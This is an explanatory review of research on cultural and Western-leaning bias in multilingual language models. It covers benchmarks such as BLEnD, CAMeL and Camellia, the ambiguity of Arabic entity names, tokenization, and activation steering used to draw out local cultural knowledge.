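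Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, tried to bring out knowledge that a model might already have. They averaged the numbers with which a model represents text internally over 1,000 sentences in, say, Amharic, and subtracted the average for other languages. They then added the difference v to the model's internal numbers h as it answered:

h′ = h + βv

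Activation steering was meant to draw out what the model knows about a place by pushing it towards the language spoken there, for example towards Amharic for Ethiopia. With the strength β set to 1, it raised scores by less than half a point on average and lowered them for some places. One reason may be that language is a poor stand-in for culture here, since Spain and Mexico both get the push towards Spanish.

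### Ireland, Egypt and Singapore

The new short-answer questions are also useful because they include small European languages and well-documented places in Asia. These are GPT-4.1's scores:

| Place and local language | Local | English |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Mandarin | 81% | 85% |
| France, French | 79% | 67% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66% | 54% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 65% | 58% |
| Sweden, Swedish | 62% | 59% |
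| Basque Country, Basque | 46% | 54% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41% | 60% |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 39% | 47% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31% | 43% |

GPT-4.1 scored highest on Singapore, and in English it scored about the same on Ireland, Sweden and Egypt, so the gap is not simply between the West and the rest. It did much worse in Irish, Basque and Amharic than in English. The amount of text about a place and in its language fits these results better than whether the place is Western, though Morocco and Sri Lanka score low even in English. Small differences between places mean little because the number of accepted answers varies. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

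### Five people and their clichés

BLEnD's most obvious weakness is how few people answered its questions for some places. The American answers came from 87 people, but for eight of the original places the same five people answered everything. The five Ethiopians were all men under 40, and four had a master's degree, so their answers are weak evidence of what preschool children eat. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that five people, sometimes from the same locality, may not represent a country, and they call for more respondents.

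On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 of five votes, or 63%. The other votes weren't necessarily errors, because people who know their country well can name different snacks. Agreement was nearly the same for the United States (3.18) and Ethiopia (3.09), so disagreement can't explain why models do so much worse on Ethiopia. Some of the questions may not suit Northern Nigeria, which had the lowest agreement and the most "I don't know" responses, almost two per question.

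Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that matching words is a crude way to mark answers, but they chose to keep it. Software that accepts answers with a similar meaning might treat a croissant for breakfast as equivalent to cake or bread, and the test is meant to measure such differences. Human markers would solve this problem but cost more.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to the design itself. They argue that questions about what people in a country usually do, such as how people in Greece celebrate New Year's Day, have no agreed answer and invite the picturesque generalisations a tourist might make. They add that translating the same questions for every country produces absurdities, such as a Chinese question about the main dish at Thanksgiving.

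The criticism that BLEnD tests clichés is only partly right. Its question writers had instructions to avoid stereotypes, and the answers come from locals, who in Ethiopia named chips as street food. A model that answers "injera" to everything loses points in the short-answer version. In the multiple-choice version, however, knowing the cliché is often enough to pick the right answer, because the other options come from other countries. As for Thanksgiving, locals could mark a question as not applicable, and Myung and colleagues dropped any question marked this way from the multiple-choice version.

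Another complaint from Branco and colleagues is stronger. Like Wang and colleagues, they note that chatbot users seldom name their country, so a test that always names one gives the model help it often won't have in practice. A model could score 95% on BLEnD and still suggest Thanksgiving recipes to someone in Madrid who asks, in Spanish, what to cook for a family holiday.

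## Why models miss Arab entities in Arabic, and whether Asian languages show the same

To see whether Western content in Arabic training text could explain the bias, Naous and colleagues trained a very simple language model on each of six Arabic collections: Wikipedia, a web crawl, 60 million tweets, international news and two sets of local news. These models predict a word from the three words before it, purely by counting:

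P(w₄ | w₁ w₂ w₃) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃)

A model built only from word counts gives "lasagna" a probability of 3% after "ate some delicious" if that phrase occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "lasagna" comes next in six of them. Any lean towards the West in such a model must come from the text.

Wikipedia produced the most Western scores on the grounded prompts, followed by international news and the web crawl. Local news and tweets produced the least Western scores. Naous and colleagues explain that many Arabic Wikipedia articles cover Western subjects. Almost half of the international news came from outlets outside Arab countries, such as Reuters and CNN, and the web crawl probably includes many pages machine-translated from English.

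The low score for tweets is less informative than it looks, because the prompts are also tweets. Larger models trained on tweets didn't do noticeably better. MARBERT scored 49% on grounded prompts, compared with 46% for ARBERT, which has the same developers but doesn't specialise in tweets. A Twitter version of AraBERT scored one point higher than the standard version at the smaller size and two points lower at the larger size.

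A model that uses only three words of context will also miss most cultural cues. If the counts show that Boston is more common than Beirut in some collection of text, that would help explain a preference for Boston, but not why larger models, which process the whole cue, hardly respond to it.

Naous and colleagues also looked for traces of translated English. An Arabic verb shows who is acting, so writers often leave out the word for "I", which English usually requires. The researchers deleted this word from the neutral prompts to see whether less English-like sentences would lower the models' scores for Western bias. Scores fell for 16 of 21 models, but 15 of the 21 changed by less than one point. BLOOM's score fell by 3.9 points and mT5-XXL's rose by 2.6. The comparison is clean because the sentences differ by only one word, but the effect is too small to matter for most models.

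### Makloube and lasagna

Naous and Xu found that models do better on Arab entities in English than in Arabic. This suggests that the content of the training text isn't the main cause, since English text presumably contains even more about the West than Arabic text does. They tested models on CAMeL-2, which expands CAMeL to 58,086 entities and pairs every entity and sentence with an English version. In English, the CBS for names and locations fell to between 15% and 30%, but food and drinks remained difficult in both languages.

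They also tested extractive question answering, in which a model has to find an entity in a text. In one tweet, a sheikh receives a delegation from a town and promises to solve its problems, and the model must copy out the name of the town. These are the shares of entities that Llama 3.3 70B found:

| Type | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
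| Locations | 81% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Women's names | 63% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| Football clubs | 69% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| Men's names | 75% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Places of worship | 82% | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| Food | 84% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Authors | 93% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Drinks | 83% | 78% | 99% | 98% |

Llama was worse in Arabic at finding nearly every type of entity, including Western ones. Only three types show a large gap between the cultures, and for two of them, authors and drinks, Llama found the Arab entities more often. AceGPT v2 70B, an adaptation of Llama 3 for Arabic, found Arab food, drinks, authors and clubs more often than Western ones, by six to nine points. But it found only 79% of Arab locations, compared with 90% of Western ones. More Arabic training may therefore help with some types of entity and not with others.

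To see whether rarity was the problem, Naous and Xu counted how often each entity occurs in mC4, a large public web crawl that stood in for the models' unpublished training data. Models did best on entities that occur between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They often did badly on very rare ones, as expected, but also on those that occur more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

The reason is that the count includes every use of the word. Makloube is a dish, but the same Arabic word also means "flipped". Lasagna, by contrast, is only ever lasagna. Suppose that the word for makloube occurs five million times and refers to the dish in 1% of cases. It then has 50,000 uses as a dish, and lasagna might have just as many. (These numbers are invented.) To decide whether the word refers to the dish in a given sentence, a reader has to combine how often it does so in general with the evidence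 from the sentence:

P(dish | sentence) / P(flipped | sentence) = P(dish) / P(flipped) × P(sentence | dish) / P(sentence | flipped)

If the sentence is 50 times more likely with the dish than with the adjective, the odds that the word means the dish are 1/99 × 50, or about 0.5, which is a probability of only about a third. "Lasagna" doesn't have this ambiguity. A language model doesn't apply this formula explicitly, but it learns from the same uneven counts. An entity that occurs 20,000 times is often easier because fewer of its uses mean something else.

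English has ambiguous names too, but capital letters usually distinguish Mark from a mark on paper. Arabic has no capitals. Naous and Xu measured the difference by checking which parts of speech the most common entities serve as in ordinary text, and calculating the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of a word's uses as each part of speech, such as noun, adjective or verb. A word that is always a noun has an entropy of 0 bits, and one split evenly between noun and adjective has 1 bit. The Arabic entities averaged 0.80 bits, compared with 0.27 for English entities written without capital letters and 0.10 with them.

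Place names provide the best evidence that ambiguity matters. Naous and Xu took the 100 most common locations in each Arab country and used a dictionary to check which of them have other meanings. Most models found close to 90% of the unambiguous names, but even those with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on the ambiguous ones. Llama's accuracy was highest for the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic. It fell to between 40% and 60% for countries with many ambiguous names. Llama's accuracy on Western places, whose names are mostly foreign words written in Arabic letters, was close to 90% for every country.

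Most of the gap disappears when Arab place names are unambiguous. Naous and Xu therefore call the bias towards Western entities "perceived", because a model can appear to favour the West when it is just better at unambiguous words. Users still get unequal results, since software that searches Arabic news for place names will miss more Arab towns than American ones.

Ambiguity explains the other types less well. Many Arab men's names are also adjectives, such as Karim, which means "generous", yet Llama found them about as often as Western men's names. Western names that look like Arabic words would be a good further test. Written in Arabic script, Ben can look the same as the word for "son of", and Yvonne the same as "iPhone". Naous and Xu mention these cases but didn't test them.

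### Persian words and single tokens

An Arabic name can also have another meaning in a different language. Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish all use the Arabic script, and a multilingual model learns from them alongside Arabic. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for instance, looks like a Persian word for "weight". The more often the spelling of an Arab location or dish occurred in these other languages, the worse models did on it. The effect was weaker for personal names, probably because people in Iran and Pakistan use many of the same ones.

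Some of this may again be ordinary ambiguity. Persian and Urdu have borrowed many Arabic words, so a spelling common in Persian is often a common word in Arabic too. Other languages can't be the whole explanation, because ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic, scored an F1 of 60% on Arab locations and 89% on Western ones. That gap is slightly wider than the one for XLM-R large, a multilingual model.

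Naous and Xu also blame the way models split words into tokens. A tokenizer gives each frequent word its own token and breaks rarer words into pieces. Models did worst on Arab locations that form a single token, especially if that token is also an ordinary word, and better on names split into pieces. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which contain more whole words, did worse on single-token names. Naous and Xu reason that when makloube is one token, it enters the model in the same form whether it means a dish or "flipped".

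A single token for makloube has to represent both of the word's meanings, but if the word were split into two tokens, the same pair would have to represent both as well. Words with a single token are by definition the frequent ones, and frequent Arabic words tend to have several uses. The number of tokens may therefore be more a sign of ambiguity than a separate cause of the models' errors. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model twice with different vocabularies, because the models in this comparison also differ in size and training data.

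None of these mechanisms explains why GPT-4 gave characters with Arab names poor families, or why models wrongly labelled more sentences with Arab entities as negative. Naous and Xu leave both questions open. In their earlier study, Naous and colleagues suggest counting how often Arab names occur near themes such as poverty in the training text, and add that later fine-tuning could strengthen such associations. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why the model suggested whisky after prayer, since it had to choose a drink rather than recognise one.

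### Orange pumpkins in Japanese

A model may also have learned the local answer but not give it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there.

They turned this into a test with almost 12,000 questions, each with one American answer and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh, and a smaller set with the American answer as the right one. One question asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers rakı and whiskey. The researchers compared two ways of telling a model where the user is:

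gap = accuracy in English with "I live in Turkey" − accuracy in Turkish without it

The gap was above 10 points for most of the seven models, and larger models usually had smaller gaps. It averaged 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali with the 8B version of Aya, a model built to be multilingual.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question, as these results for Google's Gemma 2 9B show. Guessing would give 50%.

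| Questions | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Which city do I live in? | 43% | 100% |
| Which name is mine? | 61% | 91% |
| Customs, food and laws, written by OpenAI's o1 | 56% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing benchmark | 75% | 86% |

Cities and names make up 60% of the test, and they exaggerate the problem. "I live in Turkey" almost gives away the answer when the choice is between Istanbul and Chicago, and without it nobody could be sure. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities when it had no such information, which is reasonable. The 11-point gap on CulturalBench is a better guide to everyday questions. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, uses material better suited to this kind of test. Its 2,156 questions in 12 languages cover laws, dates and measurements, which have a definite answer in each country, and they don't name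 the country.

The gap could also reflect the models' weaker Turkish or Bengali, because the two prompts differ in language as well as in the information they give. But when Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, most of the gap disappeared. The models evidently knew enough to choose the local answer, but the language of the question hadn't been enough to make them do so.

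One word helped a lot here, yet a whole sentence of Arab context made almost no difference in CAMeL. The test format probably matters more than the age of the models, which can't fully explain the difference because newer models also respond weakly to cues on the CAMeL-style test for Asian languages. Choosing between rakı and whiskey requires one judgement about a well-known drink, whereas CBS depends on how a model ranks all the entities, including obscure ones.

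When Veselovsky and colleagues named the country in prompts for stories and other open-ended texts, the results became more alike, and GPT-4o rated them as more stereotyped. They then tried activation steering, which Al Ghussin and colleagues had used on BLEnD with little success. They steered Gemma in the direction that separates prompts with "I live in Turkey" from prompts without it, rather than towards a language. This raised the share of Turkish answers from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. The stories were more varied, and GPT-4o rated them as less stereotyped, but nobody from the cultures concerned judged them.

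A direction calculated only from questions about names also worked for cities, where it raised accuracy from 43% to 67%. This suggests that Gemma has a fairly general internal signal for the user's culture. Veselovsky and colleagues saw a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures, which makes it less likely that the signal only means "not American". That was a possibility because the wrong answer in the other questions was nearly always the American one.

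### Nine Asian languages

*Camellia*, by Naous and colleagues, repeats the Arabic tests in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Native speakers helped collect 19,530 entities and 2,173 contexts from social media. In Korean, a grounded prompt reads "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try [blank]", and a neutral one reads "I'm definitely eating [blank] today". The four models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, all from 2024 or early 2025.

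The CBS on grounded prompts was mostly between 30% and 40%, so the models usually gave the local entity the higher probability. It ranged from about 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75% for authors in Vietnamese and Japanese. The score was only slightly higher on neutral prompts, so the models responded weakly to cultural cues in Asian languages too, which was the most reliable result of the Arabic study. They didn't show the overall preference for Western entities found in Arabic.

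These scores aren't directly comparable with the 45% to 60% typical of Arabic, though they look better. *Camellia* leaves out clothing and places of worship, which had some of the most Western-leaning scores in Arabic. Without them, XLM-R large's Arabic average would fall from 54% to 46%. *Camellia* also multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens instead of averaging them. The Chinese name Weili has two characters, and Valentina, written in Chinese, has four. If each character were one token with a probability of 10%, multiplying would give Weili 1% and Valentina 0.01%, while averaging would give both 10%. Multiplying therefore favours short names, which in Chinese and Korean are usually the local ones.

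The same effect could help explain why translating the prompts into English raised the CBS to between 40% and 70% for the Asian cultures, even though it made the models less Western for Arabic. Naous and colleagues suggest that English training text contains too little about Asian entities. That may be right, but in English a model is also more likely to break Asian names than Western ones into many tokens, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities then lowers the Asian names' scores.

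Qwen scored best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and Llama did better than Qwen in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. In each case the better model had more tokens in the relevant script, which Naous and colleagues take as a sign that it had seen more text in that script. This supports the idea that training data matters, though it seems to conflict with the Arabic finding that very large vocabularies do harm. The two results come from different tasks, and a large vocabulary may help a model rank entities without helping it recognise ambiguous ones.

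The sentiment results differ from the Arabic ones. Llama and Gemma tended to associate Western entities with negative sentiment, and Qwen often associated Asian entities with positive sentiment, particularly in Indian languages. Since the sentences were otherwise identical, the entity must have caused the difference. But the direction depends on the model, so the negative treatment of Arab entities in the earlier study doesn't generalize to all non-Western cultures.

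Extraction often favoured the local culture as well. These are the shares of entities that two of the models found:

| Language | Llama, Asian | Llama, Western | Gemma, Asian | Gemma, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 95% | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| Japanese | 91% | 84% | 82% | 65% |
| Korean | 92% | 82% | 92% | 84% |
| Hindi | 95% | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| Gujarati | 88% | 73% | 86% | 80% |
| Vietnamese | 75% | 88% | 94% | 90% |
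| Urdu | 75% | 80% | 82% | 61% |

Llama and Qwen did worse on local entities than on Western ones in both Vietnamese and Urdu. The writing system alone does not seem to explain this, because other models did better on local entities in the same scripts. Urdu uses the Arabic script, so Pakistani place names could look like Arabic or Persian words, but Gemma found far more of the Pakistani entities than the Western ones. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, so Western names can keep their original spelling and may be easier to spot, but Gemma and Aya did slightly better on the Vietnamese ones.
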